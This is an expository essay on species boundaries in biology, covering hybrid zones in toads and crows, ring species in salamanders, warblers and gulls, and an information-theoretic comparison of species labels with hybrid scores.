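The simplest explanation for gaps between groups is that populations diverge in separate places and the intermediate ones die out. Imagine ten islands in a row, each with its own population of snails. The shells average 11 millimetres on the first island, 12 on the second, and so on up to 20 on the tenth. A storm then kills the snails on islands four to seven. The surviving populations average 11 to 13 millimetres or 18 to 20, which leaves a wide gap even though 15-millimetre snails were no less fit. But if the survivors spread to the same island and bred freely, their descendants would soon fill the gap, so something other than separation and extinction has to keep the groups apart once they meet.

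**Reproductive isolation** can keep groups apart, and it may arise by accident. Suppose a mountain range divides a population that carries two genes, *a* and *b*. On one side, a new version *A* replaces *a* and works well with *b*. On the other side, *B* replaces *b* and works well with *a*. Neither population passes through a harmful stage. But no animal has carried *A* and *B* together, and if the two work badly together, hybrids will be weak or sterile. The longer the populations stay apart, the more such conflicts can build up. Coyne thinks nearly all reproductive barriers begin as by-products of this sort.

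Roux and colleagues found that gene flow stops as divergence grows, which fits this account well. Rieseberg and colleagues also found that named species matched visible clusters more often in groups with stronger barriers, though barriers explained only about 22% of the variation. Time could explain part of this link, since species that separated long ago should be both more isolated and easier to tell apart. The evidence that barriers respond to contact is better. Fruit fly species that live in the same area refuse each other as mates at smaller genetic distances than species that live apart. This suggests that natural selection strengthens the barrier when mating with the other species wastes eggs or sperm.

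The third possible cause is **separate niches**. If a lake offers food on the bottom and in open water, a fish with an intermediate body may be poor at feeding in either place. Two forms can then persist even while they interbreed, as long as selection removes intermediates as fast as mating produces them. Sticklebacks and other fish have repeatedly evolved such pairs in different lakes. Accidents of separation and extinction would be unlikely to produce the same two forms each time.

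Separate niches can also explain gaps among organisms that never mate. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that reproduce without sex, still form clearly distinguishable species, and Mallet and colleagues think ecological selection is probably the reason. Bacteria are a less clear test because they sometimes take in DNA from other bacteria and replace some of their own with it. *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage* attributes the clusters in one group of ocean bacteria to this exchange. If close relatives exchange DNA more often than distant ones, the exchange keeps each cluster uniform, much as interbreeding does in animals.

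Finally, **a continuum of sexual organisms may be unstable**. For example, animals might be spread evenly along a range of body sizes, with 100 at each size, and mate only with others of their own size but compete for food with animals of many sizes. If one size drops to 80 animals by chance, they have 20% fewer potential mates but almost as much competition as before. If mates are hard to find, they will leave fewer young each, and their numbers will fall further. Sizes that happen to be more common will gain, until the even spread has broken into clusters. But if animals also compete only with others of their own size, the 80 have 20% less competition, which may make up for the shortage of mates.

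In this account, clusters can form even when the food supply is continuous and no outside barrier exists. Mallet and colleagues cite several mathematical models in which one interbreeding population splits into two genetic clusters without first separating in space, although the models differ in what drives the split. Field evidence for this cause is harder to find. The account predicts that sexual organisms should form clearer clusters than asexual ones. Rieseberg and colleagues found that named species matched clusters less often in groups with asexual members, but they had another explanation, that hybrids able to reproduce without sex can persist as intermediates. Mate-finding also cannot explain the bdelloid rotifers.

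These causes can work together. A population may split in two when a mountain range rises, adapt to different food on either side, and accumulate genetic conflicts as a by-product. Researchers have trouble working out the order of events. DNA evidence suggests that about 80% of the animal pairs now exchanging genes have done so ever since they split, but Roux and colleagues found that their method could confidently detect an earlier period of isolation only if it had lasted at least 60% of the time since the split. Monnet and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that animal species usually form while still interbreeding.

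A gap also requires the members of each group to stay reasonably alike. Mayr's followers attributed this similarity to gene flow, but Ehrlich and Raven objected that distant populations of many species, such as the Californian butterflies they studied, hardly ever exchange migrants. If so, a species might be just a collection of local populations that have not yet had time to diverge. Rieseberg and Burke (2001), in *The biological reality of species*, call this conclusion premature. One reason is that a highly beneficial gene can spread through a species even when migration is rare, because selection makes it more common wherever it arrives. Such genes could keep distant populations similar in the traits that matter most, while the rest of their DNA diverges.

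### When any domain should have gaps

These causes can all operate outside biology. A domain should have gaps when only a few arrangements are stable, as with chemical elements, when something removes intermediates faster than mixing produces them, or when things descend from one another by copying and many lines of descent die out. Spanish and Romanian, for example, both grew out of Latin by small steps, but nobody now speaks most of the intermediate forms, so the two are easy to tell apart.

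Gaps should be absent when many small, independent influences add up, as they do in human height, and when intermediate forms do as well as others. Gaps should also be hard to find when neighbours keep mixing along an unbroken chain. For example, villagers across a region may understand the next village's dialect even though those at opposite ends cannot understand each other. Gaps that exist at one place and time can also disappear when an observer considers distant places or the past as well.

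When there are gaps at several levels, two learners could agree on where the gaps are but name groups at different levels, as ornithologists do. For example, one bacteriologist might name the groups at 95% similarity and another the groups at 99.5%.

Learners can also agree on a boundary that isn't real. In Murray and colleagues' simulation, the gap existed only in the sample. Two learners who studied that sample would probably have found the same boundary, but a third with a more even sample of the same tree would not have. To tell whether a shared category reflects the world, we need to compare learners whose samples have different biases.

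## Hybrid zones: what happens where two groups meet and interbreed

Populations that have diverged in separate places sometimes spread until they meet. They stay separate if they no longer interbreed, and eventually merge if they interbreed freely and their young do well. But many pairs produce hybrids along a narrow strip of land and remain different on either side of it. Such a strip can last for thousands of years, so biologists can use it to find out whether two groups stay distinct when nothing completely isolates them.

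### Why a hybrid zone can stay narrow

Suppose a biologist walks across a hybrid zone and samples DNA from the animals every kilometre. At the start, nearly all of them carry version *A* of some gene, and at the end nearly all carry version *B*. In between, *B* becomes steadily more common. A gradual change across space in the frequency of a gene version or the average of a trait is called a cline. Its width, *w*, is the distance the full change would take if it happened at its steepest rate throughout. In a typical S-shaped cline, the frequency of *B* rises from about 12% to about 88% over that distance.

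If hybrids did as well as other animals, the cline would go on widening for ever:

*w* = 2.51 *σ* √*T*

Here *T* is the number of generations since the populations met, and *σ* is the dispersal distance, roughly how far from its birthplace an animal breeds (strictly, the standard deviation of that distance, measured along the line of the walk). *Concordant morphological and molecular clines in a contact zone* applies this formula to two species of toad in northwest France, whose cline is about 30 km wide. If the toads disperse 1 km per generation, the cline should have grown wider than that within about 400 years, but the zone has probably existed for several thousand.

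Selection against hybrids can stop the widening. Animals keep arriving from both sides and mating in the middle, but if their mixed young die early or leave few offspring, fewer of the foreign genes travel any further. The cline settles at the width where selection removes them as fast as movement brings them in:

*w* = √(8*σ*² / *s*)

Here *s* is the strength of selection, the fraction by which having one copy of each version, rather than two matching copies, reduces an animal's survival and reproduction. With *σ* = 1 km and *s* = 0.2, the width is √(8 × 1² / 0.2) = √40, or about 6.3 km. Without selection, the same *σ* would give a cline about 79 km wide after 1,000 generations. The second formula does not include *T*, so a zone that has reached this balance has the same width whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 generations old.

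The formula comes from adding two changes that occur each generation in *p*, the frequency of *B* at position *x*. Movement smooths the cline, changing *p* by (*σ*²/2) × d²*p*/d*x*². Selection steepens it, because whichever version is rarer in a place occurs more often in mixed pairs and so becomes rarer still. This changes *p* by *s* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). In a stable zone the two changes cancel at every point. The curve *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−4*x*/*w*)) meets this condition when *w*² = 8*σ*²/*s*. This approximation works best when selection is fairly weak.

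Doubling the dispersal distance therefore doubles the width, but selection must be four times as strong to halve it. A very narrow zone needs strong selection, short dispersal or both. *Hybrid zone analysis confirms cryptic species of banded newt* reports a zone only 3.37 km wide between two groups of newts that disperse about 0.62 km per generation. Without selection, the zone should be about 76 km wide by now.

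Selection can also depend on the environment. *The puzzle of plant hybridisation* describes zones in which hybrids do better than either parent, but only in a habitat intermediate between the parents' own. In other places, the parents' habitats form a patchwork, and the populations meet at the edge of every patch. If hybrids are instead weaker everywhere, the zone isn't tied to a particular place and can drift across the landscape.

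### Fire-bellied toads

The best-known measurements come from two small European toads. *Bombina bombina* breeds in lowland ponds that hold water for much of the year, and *B. variegata* breeds in short-lived pools in the hills. Tadpoles in ponds have to hide from predators, while those in pools have to grow up before the water dries. *Tadpoles of hybridising fire-bellied toads (B. bombina and B. variegata)* (Smolinský, Baláž and Nürnberger, 2020) reports that in laboratory tests, *B. variegata* tadpoles swam around more and dragonfly larvae attacked them more often.

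Szymura and Barton (1986), in *Genetic analysis of a hybrid zone between the fire-bellied toads Bombina bombina*, studied the zone near Kraków in southern Poland, using five enzymes that differ between the two species. Most of the change in each enzyme occurred within 6.15 km. The five clines nearly coincided, and they matched the clines in body form and in mitochondrial DNA, which toads inherit only from their mothers. The zone lies where lowland gives way to hills, but that transition is broad. Because so many unrelated traits changed together, and hybrids had more deformities and higher mortality, Szymura and Barton concluded that selection against hybrids was mainly responsible for the clines.

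Szymura and Barton estimated dispersal from the genes instead of following toads. A pure toad that enters the zone brings a complete set of its own species' gene versions, and mating breaks up the set over the generations. The more strongly the versions still go together at the centre, the further toads must be travelling. This gave a dispersal distance of 890 metres and, from the width of the clines, an effective selection of 0.17 on each enzyme. Putting these values into the formula gives a width of √(8 × 0.89² / 0.17), or about 6.1 km. Because Szymura and Barton inferred the selection from the width, this result checks only the arithmetic, not the theory.

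Each version of an enzyme was selected against almost entirely because it was inherited with many other genes that worked badly in hybrids. In a follow-up, *The genetic structure of the hybrid zone between the fire-bellied toads*, Szymura and Barton (1991) added a second crossing 200 km away, near Przemyśl. The clines had the same average shape there, and a survey from more than 50 years earlier gave no sign that the zone had moved far. They estimated that hybrids were on average 58% as fit as pure toads. The number of genes responsible is much less certain, since they estimated 300 in the earlier paper and 55 in the later one.

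Two crossings of one zone may not be typical. In *Revisiting a speciation classic*, Dufresnes, Suchan and colleagues (2021) studied 11 places in central and eastern Europe where the toads meet. They could fit clines in seven of them, with widths from 2.1 to 11.4 km. Width did not visibly vary with the age of the contact or the local lineage of *B. variegata*, but all the contacts date from after the last ice age, so their ages differ little.

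But genes still cross these narrow zones. In the Ukrainian part of the Carpathians, Dufresnes and colleagues tested 33 populations for six enzymes and found versions from the other species in all but three, some as far as 60 km from the zone. Near Bochnia in Poland, where the team used 1,883 DNA markers, toads on the *B. variegata* side had 2–7% of their ancestry from *B. bombina*. In 1986 Szymura and Barton estimated that the zone slows an ordinary gene, one that neither helps nor harms its carrier, by the same amount as 220 km of normal toad habitat, with a margin of error from 48 to 415 km. The zone would hardly delay a gene that benefits its carrier.

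### One peak or two

Mallet's test for species looks for two peaks among animals from one place and time. The five enzymes provide ten gene copies per toad, so each toad can be scored from 0 to 10 by how many of its copies are typical of *B. variegata*. If toads at the centre of the zone mated at random, with both species' versions equally common, about 66% of them would score from 4 to 6, and only about 2% would score 0, 1, 9 or 10. If they strongly preferred their own kind, nearly all the scores would fall into two peaks at the ends, and the toads would count as two species.

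Most populations in the middle of the toads' hybrid zones have a single peak. In one population near Chernivtsi in Ukraine, Dufresnes and colleagues found that every toad had around half its ancestry from each species. Applied strictly, the test makes *B. bombina* and *B. variegata* one species, even though their lineages split more than six million years ago and they differ in their bodies, their calls and the places they breed. Mallet and colleagues acknowledge that even biologists who define species by interbreeding are reluctant to merge them. The test's result also depends on the site, because at a few other sites the two toads form two peaks and so count as separate species.

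The South American butterflies *Heliconius himera* and *H. erato* show the opposite result. Mallet (2012) reports that hybrids make up only about 10% of the butterflies at the centre of their zone (he had earlier estimated 5%), and the genetic scores form two clear peaks. Yet experimenters found no hybrid sterility and no extra deaths among hybrid young. The two groups stay distinct largely because they prefer mates of their own kind and live in somewhat different habitats.

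The number of peaks depends more on how often animals produce hybrids than on how badly those hybrids do. When neighbours mate at random, most of the young born at the centre are mixed, and mixed animals still predominate even if many of them die. Few hybrids are born if animals mostly choose mates from their own group. Strong selection against hybrids narrows the zone, but does not by itself divide the animals inside it into two distinct groups.

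The result can also depend on how large an area the biologist samples. *Bimodal hybrid zones and the scale of a snail* (Schilthuizen 2000) gives the example of two forms of a Cretan land snail, which moves about a metre a year. Their hybrid zone runs for some 10 km along a cliff and varies from a few metres wide to more than 300. A 10-by-10-metre square contains mostly hybrids where the zone is wide, which gives one peak, but includes pure snails from both sides where it is narrow, which gives two. A large enough square would give two peaks everywhere, and a tiny one would give a single peak everywhere.

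Chris Jiggins and Mallet, whose work had prompted the objection, replied that a sample should come from an area small enough for the animals to mix freely. By that standard, they would count one peak all along the cliff. They also warned that two peaks can look like one if a biologist examines only a few genes and those genes differ only slightly between the groups. Examining more genes may then reveal two separate peaks. A single peak is therefore weak evidence unless the genes examined clearly differ between the two groups.

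### A boundary for feathers but not for most genes

All the traits that Szymura and Barton measured in the toads change at the same place, so a biologist could predict the rest fairly well from any one of them. This is close to the redundancy that a natural latent needs. European crows are different. The all-black carrion crow and the grey-bodied hooded crow meet in a hybrid zone that runs roughly north to south through central Europe. An observer can tell which side of the zone they are on by the colour of the crows.

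Poelstra, Vijay and colleagues (2014), in *The genomic landscape underlying phenotypic integrity in the face of gene flow*, looked for the same boundary in the crows' DNA. They found 8.4 million positions where the DNA letter varied between crows. Only 82 of these, about one in 100,000, had one letter in every carrion crow in the sample and another in every hooded crow. All but one of the 82 lay in a single stretch of less than two million letters, which contains genes involved in colouring and vision. Across most of the rest of the genome, genes had passed between the two groups far beyond the strip where crows have mixed plumage.

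A plausible explanation is that crows choose mates partly by colour. A hybrid with the wrong plumage may have trouble finding a partner, so the colour genes rarely spread far. Most other genes don't affect a crow's appearance. Once a few hybrids have bred with either group, mating separates those genes from the colour genes, so they can keep spreading.

Later work covering more of the crows' range shows that plumage is a poor guide to overall genetic divergence. *Evolution of heterogeneous genome differentiation across multiple contact zones* describes black crows both west and east of the grey ones, with a second hybrid zone in Siberia. *Reconciling Gene Tree Discordance and Biogeography in European Crows* compares 14.8 million variable positions and finds that the most diverged European and Middle Eastern populations are those of Spain and Iraq, at opposite ends of the range, rather than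 the black and grey neighbours on either side of the central European zone.

According to *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds*, some ornithologists treat the two crows as subspecies because their genomes are nearly uniform and they still interbreed, while others treat them as full species because they do not seem to mate at random. A learner given photographs and a learner given a random sample of DNA would agree about the toads. With the crows, the first would form two clear groups, but the second might not divide the birds along the same line at all.

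### How many species hybridise

How much leaky species boundaries matter depends on how common they are, and estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count hybridisation differently. In Britain, 25% of plant species hybridise, but *Patterns of Hybridization in Plants* (2015) cites only 3.2% for Concord, Massachusetts. The lower figure comes from a survey Ernst Mayr did to test his own species concept. According to Mallet's *Hybridization as an invasion of the genome*, Mayr counted hybridisation only if it erased the distinction between the parent species.

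Mallet estimates that around 10% of animal species hybridise in the wild with at least one other species. He thinks this is too low, because people overlook hybrids between species that look alike. Nobody has recorded a hybrid among the drab warblers of Europe and its surroundings, whereas 24% of the brightly coloured New World warblers hybridise. For fruit flies the figure is only 1% of some 1,700 species, but four of the nine known crosses come from the three groups that geneticists have studied most. The estimate also depends on how taxonomists separate species from subspecies, since Mallet excludes crosses between subspecies. If taxonomists reclassified many of those subspecies as species, the share of species that hybridise would rise.

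The proportion of hybrids varies even more. Among *Heliconius* species that live side by side, most kinds of hybrid make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 butterflies, but in some swallowtails, hybrids locally exceed 80% of the population.

Genome sequencing has raised the estimates, because it can detect crosses that took place long ago. Hunnicutt and Schumer, in *Hybridization in Animal Evolution*, report a broad consensus that many animal species, and perhaps most, have hybridised with close relatives at some time. Most studies that have searched whole genomes for signs of hybridisation have found them. Some human populations, for example, exchanged genes with Neanderthals and Denisovans about 2,000 generations ago. Here too, some genes crossed the boundary between groups and others did not. Large stretches of the modern human genome contain unusually little Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA. These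 stretches are rich in functionally important DNA, which suggests that selection removed the foreign versions.

### Real groups or a continuum

Whether a hybrid zone is evidence against gaps between groups depends on the area sampled. Suppose a zone 6 km wide separates two toad populations that each extend 300 km, with toads spread evenly throughout. Only about 1% of the toads live in the zone, so a sample from the whole range would show two dense groups with few intermediates. But a sample from the middle of the zone could consist almost entirely of intermediates. The butterflies come much closer to having a gap even at the centre of their hybrid zone.

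Group membership has no sharp boundary in either case, and the problem extends beyond the hybrid zone. A toad from 20 km away with 4% foreign ancestry clearly belongs with its neighbours, but a rule that reserved the name *B. variegata* for pure animals would exclude it. A rule that allowed some foreign ancestry would need a cutoff, as the Scottish rule for wildcats does. Whether to describe such animals by a label or a score is a separate problem.

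Biologists who regard the groups as real can point to how long they have lasted. The toads have exchanged genes since their lineages first separated, yet they still differ in dozens of ways, and wherever they meet, the change from one to the other takes place within a few kilometres. Dufresnes and colleagues conclude that interbreeding need not undo the formation of species. Hunnicutt and Schumer note that many older hybrid zones have stayed stable for as long as biologists have watched them, often with few hybrids. If the groups were only a convenient way of dividing a continuum, it would be hard to explain why enzymes, body form and mitochondrial DNA all change at the same place.

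Those who favour a continuum give more weight to the genes that pass between groups. Hybrid zones range from those with a single peak, like the toads', to those with two, like the butterflies', and beyond these are species that overlap but never interbreed. Mallet takes this series as evidence that varieties turn into species by degrees. Szymura and Barton themselves wrote that their two toads "need not evolve independently", since useful genes can cross. Groups can also disappear locally, as in the Mátra Mountains of Hungary, where an isolated population of *B. variegata* is gradually merging into *B. bombina*.

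The toads are good evidence for real groups, while most of the crow genome fits a continuum better. The two cases differ in how many independent traits change together. A learner who classified the toads by enzymes, calls or body shape would arrive at nearly the same two groups each time, and moving the line on the map by a kilometre would reclassify only animals that were already hard to classify. The boundary between the crows is based on plumage and the few genes behind it, so finding it depends on looking at plumage.

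## Ring species: whether a chain of small steps defeats a category

A hybrid zone contains animals that nobody can classify, but a biologist can still name the groups on either side of it. In a ring species, even the groups are hard to name. Each population around a geographic barrier interbreeds with the next, so the interbreeding concept gives no reason to separate any pair of neighbours, but the populations at the two ends live side by side without interbreeding, as different species do.

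### Why interbreeding cannot sort a ring

A relation can sort things into non-overlapping groups only if it is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one pair to the next. If Ann shares a birthday with Bob, and Bob shares his with Cara, then Ann and Cara share a birthday, so birthdays divide people into such groups. "Can interbreed with" is not transitive, and neither is "lives within a mile of", because Ann and Cara could both live within a mile of Bob, on opposite sides, and be more than a mile from each other.

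Suppose eleven populations form a chain. The compatibility of two populations is how well crosses between them succeed compared with crosses within one population, and here it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. The two ends then have a compatibility of about 35% (0.9^10). If a biologist puts two populations in the same species when their compatibility is at least 50%, populations six steps apart qualify (53%) but populations seven steps apart do not (48%). The largest groups in which every pair qualifies are populations 1–7, 2–8, 3–9, 4–10 and 5–11, and populations 5, 6 and 7 belong to all five. Real compatibility need not fall by the same fraction at every step, but the groups will overlap whenever neighbours qualify and the ends do not.

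The biologist could avoid the overlap by putting two populations in one species whenever a chain of compatible neighbours connects them. This rule is transitive, but it puts all eleven populations in one species, including the two ends that fail the 50% standard. It also makes whether the two ends share a species depend on other animals. If populations 3 to 8 died out, the survivors would become two species, although none of them had changed.

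Jerry Coyne compares ring species to dog breeds in *There are no ring species* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014). A Chihuahua and a Great Dane cannot produce young together, but they are linked by breeds of intermediate size, each able to breed with the next. If all the breeds lived in one kennel, their descendants would eventually be mongrels with both Chihuahua and Great Dane genes. Coyne thinks that in theory a whole ring belongs to one species for the same reason, though he calls the choice between one species and two a judgement call.

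The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but repeating that reasoning enough times implies that a single grain is a heap. A common response is that "heap" has no sharp boundary. Anyone who needs one can still define a heap as at least 500 grains, an arbitrary rule that sorts every pile without contradiction.

A ring is harder to classify because a boundary anywhere along the chain separates neighbours that interbreed, which contradicts the rule meant to define the groups. The ends also meet in one place, so anyone can observe whether animals from the two ends mate. In a straight chain, whether they could interbreed is a hypothetical question that a biologist might reasonably leave open.

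### Salamanders around a valley

*Ensatina eschscholtzii* is a salamander that needs moist forest, so it cannot live on the dry floor of California's Central Valley. *Asymmetric reproductive isolation between terminal forms of the salamander ring species* describes the history that the zoologist Robert Stebbins proposed. The salamanders began in northern California or southern Oregon and spread south in two arms, one through the coastal ranges and the other along the Sierra Nevada. The arms eventually met in southern California.

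In *Predictors for reproductive isolation in a ring species complex*, Pereira, Monahan and Wake (2011) measured interbreeding at 13 places where genetically distinct salamander populations meet. Hybrids made up at least 75% of the salamanders at eight of the ten contacts around the ring, and at least half at the other two. The share was 35.9% about midway down the ring, where coastal salamanders had crossed the valley and met those of the Sierra Nevada, and 11.1% and 5.7% at two contacts between the ends of the ring. The few hybrids at those last two contacts were first-generation crosses or the offspring of such a cross and a pure salamander, which suggests that hybrids rarely breed.

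Most of these samples were small, with six to 23 salamanders at each contact around the ring, so the individual percentages are rough. The overall trend is more reliable, and it shows that populations interbred less the more their nuclear DNA differed. Differences in climate and vegetation did not predict how much they interbred. Pereira and colleagues concluded that reproductive isolation was probably a by-product of general genetic divergence, for example during long periods apart.

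The chain has not always been continuous. Coyne points to sharp genetic breaks between some neighbouring populations, which steady gene flow should have prevented. He adds that geologists think it very unlikely that two unbroken corridors of forest lasted the millions of years the ring took to form. David Wake, who studied the salamanders intensively, had also concluded by 1997 that populations had probably separated and met again several times.

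### Warblers around Tibet

The greenish warbler (*Phylloscopus trochiloides*) lives in forests around the Tibetan Plateau. A western and an eastern form meet in central Siberia, and a chain of populations connects them through the Himalayas and China. According to Coyne, the males' songs became more complex along both arms of the ring, but in different ways, so females in Siberia did not respond to males of the other form.

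In *Speciation by distance in a ring species* (2005), the biologist Darren Irwin and his colleagues tested whether genes flowed along the chain. The genetic markers they studied differed clearly between the two Siberian forms but changed gradually through the populations to the south. They considered this the strongest evidence yet that distance could turn one species into two while neighbouring populations kept exchanging genes.

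*Genomic divergence in a ring species complex* (2014), by Miguel Alcaide, Irwin and colleagues, revised the earlier account with more detailed data from more than 2,000 places in the genomes of 95 birds. The researchers found that populations had spent long periods apart both in the north and in the western Himalayas, where the two sides now interbreed extensively. They also found that the two Siberian forms had occasionally interbred.

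*The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies* (Irwin, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 257 birds and about a million positions in the genome. Of 93 birds from the Siberian contact area, one had an eastern parent and a parent that was half eastern and half western. The team also examined 12 large blocks of DNA that differ between regions. About half of the eastern Siberian birds (34 of 69) carried western DNA in one to three of these blocks, but no western Siberian bird carried eastern DNA in any of them.

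The southern chain is much less divided. In the western Himalayas, much of the genetic change takes place over about 200 km along the Chenab River. Birds there carry many different mixtures of DNA from the two sides, which indicates many generations of interbreeding. The warblers' range has a gap in eastern China, but Irwin and colleagues sampled three birds from a newly discovered breeding site inside it, near Beijing. These birds resembled the eastern Siberian form but had some DNA typical of populations further south, so genes have probably crossed the gap too.

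### Gulls around the Arctic

Ernst Mayr's best-known ring consisted of large gulls. He proposed that they spread from the region of the Caspian and Aral Seas to the Arctic coast, then west to Europe and east through Siberia to North America. In his account, North American herring gulls then crossed the Atlantic and settled in Europe. They live there as a separate species beside lesser black-backed gulls, supposedly the other end of the chain.

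*The herring gull complex is not a ring species* (Liebers, de Knijff and Helbig, 2004) rejects this history. According to *Introgressive hybridization and the evolutionary history of the herring gull complex* (Sternkopf, Liebers-Helbig and colleagues, 2010), the earlier study found two distantly related groups of mitochondrial DNA, which probably came from two ancient refuges, one by the Atlantic and one in the Aral–Caspian region. European herring gulls did not descend from North American ones. They and lesser black-backed gulls diverged in separate places and met later, so the two species are not the ends of one chain.

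The gulls are a poor example of a ring species, but they also provide little support for sharp boundaries between species. Sternkopf and colleagues found mitochondrial DNA from both ancient groups in each of the European herring gull, the glaucous gull and the great black-backed gull. They think interbreeding could explain this.

### Whether a broken ring still counts

Coyne concluded in 2014 that there are no good ring species. By his definition, the ends of a true ring must have become reproductively isolated without any geographic break in the chain between them. The salamanders and warblers don't qualify because their populations were once separated, and the gulls don't qualify because they probably never formed a continuous ring.

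Alcaide and colleagues suggest that such rings are rare because the climate changes faster than reproductive isolation evolves. Even if each break is unlikely, a long chain has many chances to break. Suppose a chain has ten links, each with a 5% chance of breaking in any 100,000 years. Over a million years, the chance that no link breaks is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Kuchta and Wake (2016), in *Wherefore and Whither the Ring Species?*, agree that nobody has found an ideal ring but think biologists have made the standard too strict. In their view, a ring species needs only a history that produced a ring-shaped range and a single border where populations are reproductively isolated. They argue that such rings still show one species gradually becoming two, as Darwin proposed, whether taxonomists call the result one species or several.

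Monjaraz-Ruedas, Starrett and colleagues (2024), in *Broken Ring Speciation in California Mygalomorph Spiders (Nemesiidae, Calisoga)*, argue that biologists should treat broken rings as the normal case. They studied burrowing spiders that also live around the Central Valley. At one site near the end of the ring, spiders from two lineages burrow only 10 metres apart with no sign of interbreeding. But gene flow is limited elsewhere in the ring too, so the spiders are a weaker example than the salamanders of a chain that interbreeds all the way round.

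Coyne disagrees with Kuchta and Wake mainly about what a ring species has to demonstrate, and less about what happened. His objection is decisive if the question is whether new species can form without any geographic separation, because a chain that was once broken cannot show this. It matters much less if the question is whether interbreeding can sort animals into exclusive groups. If neighbouring populations interbreed now but those at the ends do not interbreed with each other, the relation is not transitive, even if a glacier once divided the chain.

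### What a ring would and would not defeat

A single ring in which all neighbours interbreed freely and the ends never do would show that the interbreeding concept cannot always give sharp, exclusive membership. The warblers come close, but their ends still exchange a few genes. If any gene flow makes two populations one species, the whole ring is a single species and the contradiction disappears. It returns if the concept allows a little interbreeding between species, as it must to count the many accepted species that occasionally hybridise as separate.

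Whether the ends of a particular ring count as separate species can then depend on the cutoff. Mallet's limit for separate species is about 1% hybridisation per generation. One of 93 Siberian warblers was a recent hybrid, which is close to that limit, though a single bird is too little evidence to estimate a rate. The salamanders at the ends of their ring probably exceed the limit, even though their hybrids seem to leave few descendants.

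Irwin and colleagues say that all recognised ring species show signs of past division, which is some evidence that long continua tend to break, for reasons such as changes in climate. The small number of known rings is weaker evidence, because a ring can form only around a barrier of roughly the right shape, and biologists would rarely notice the same pattern in a straight chain whose ends never meet. A break can close again, as it did in the western Himalayas.

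A clean ring would contain groups that are close rivals. In the chain of eleven populations, groups 1–7 and 2–8 are equally good candidates for a category, and a longer chain with smaller steps would contain even closer rivals. But a learner could avoid choosing between such groups by learning how compatibility declines with distance along the chain, and that concept might have no close rival.

Broken rings give learners more obvious places to draw boundaries, but as with the crows, learners who study different traits may find different ones. Biologists recognise seven subspecies of *Ensatina* by colour pattern, and these do not follow the deepest genetic breaks. Irwin told his university, UBC, that it was "remarkable" how gradually the warblers' plumage and song change around the ring, given the past breaks in gene flow. Warblers in part of the western Himalayas share one form of a block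 of DNA with eastern populations, but the Nepalese birds between them lack that form. A learner who studied only that block would group birds from opposite sides of the ring and leave out those in the middle.

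## A worked comparison of a species label and a hybrid score

A biologist can use either a species label, such as "wildcat", or a hybrid score to describe an animal from a hybrid zone. The theory of natural latents gives a way to compare the two. A good summary should account for everything we can learn about one part of the animal from another (mediation), and we should be able to work out the summary from either part alone (redundancy).

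To illustrate these tests, the calculation below applies them to three invented populations. Each animal has many genetic markers, which are places in the genome where the DNA comes in two types, A and B. We divide the markers at random into two halves and measure how much information, in bits, one half gives about the other. Then we calculate how much of that shared information a label or a score accounts for.

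### Two separate species

In the first population, half the animals belong to species A and half to species B, and the two never interbreed. Each marker shows type A with probability 0.9 in species A and 0.1 in species B. The label mediates exactly, because once we know that an animal belongs to species A, we expect about 90% of the markers we haven't checked to show type A, whatever the checked ones showed.

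Before we look at any markers, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. A single marker reduces this to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

With three markers, all three agree 73% of the time. The odds in favour of one species are then 729 to 1, which leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty about the species. In the other 27% of cases, the markers split two to one, the odds are 9 to 1, and 0.47 bits remain. The average is about 0.14 bits, and it falls quickly as we add markers.

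| Markers in each half | Uncertainty about the label (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.003 |

With ten markers in each half, the label is therefore very close to an exact natural latent.

A finer score would not improve the forecast. Suppose each half has 1,000 markers, and two animals of species A show type A at 880 and 915 of the markers in the first half. The best forecast for the second half is 900 for both animals, because the difference between 880 and 915 is noise.

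### Every degree of mixture

In the second population, hybrid scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The markers now differ completely between the two parent populations, and we read one gene copy at each marker. The probability that a marker shows type A therefore equals the share of the animal's ancestry that comes from A. Reading the markers of an animal with a score of 0.7 is like repeatedly tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

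Wentworth and Lorell work through the coin version. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and finds the median result, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the median is whichever came up more often. For the animals, the median corresponds to the label "closer to parent A", which we give to an animal if most of its markers in one half show type A.

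The second batch of tosses leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. Wentworth and Lorell note that 1,000 tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of 0.5. This is true of about 6% of coins, and each contributes roughly 1 bit, for an average of about 0.06 bits. By their theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

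So the label "closer to parent A" does well on redundancy, but it does badly on mediation. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied how much past observations tell us about future ones. If the observations depend on *K* unknown continuous quantities, this information grows with the number of observations, *N*, roughly as

(*K*/2) log₂ *N*

The score is the only unknown here, so each doubling of the markers adds about half a bit to the information the two halves share. With 1,000 markers in each half, they share about 3.9 bits. The label accounts for about 0.94 of these (1 − 0.058), which leaves nearly 3 bits unexplained.

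As we read more markers, the label becomes easier to recover but leaves more shared information between the halves unexplained. With 10,000 markers in each half, the uncertainty about the label falls to about 0.02 bits, while the unexplained information rises to about 4.6 bits. In the population of two separate species, the halves can never share more than 1 bit, however many markers we read.

The label does not capture the difference between the two animals with 880 and 915 type A markers. In the mixed population, the best forecasts for their second halves are about 879 and 914, so a difference that was noise between members of one species now helps predict the rest of the animal.

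The hybrid score captures this difference. It mediates exactly, because the markers are independent given the score. But we can only estimate the score from one half of the markers. For an animal with a score of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016.

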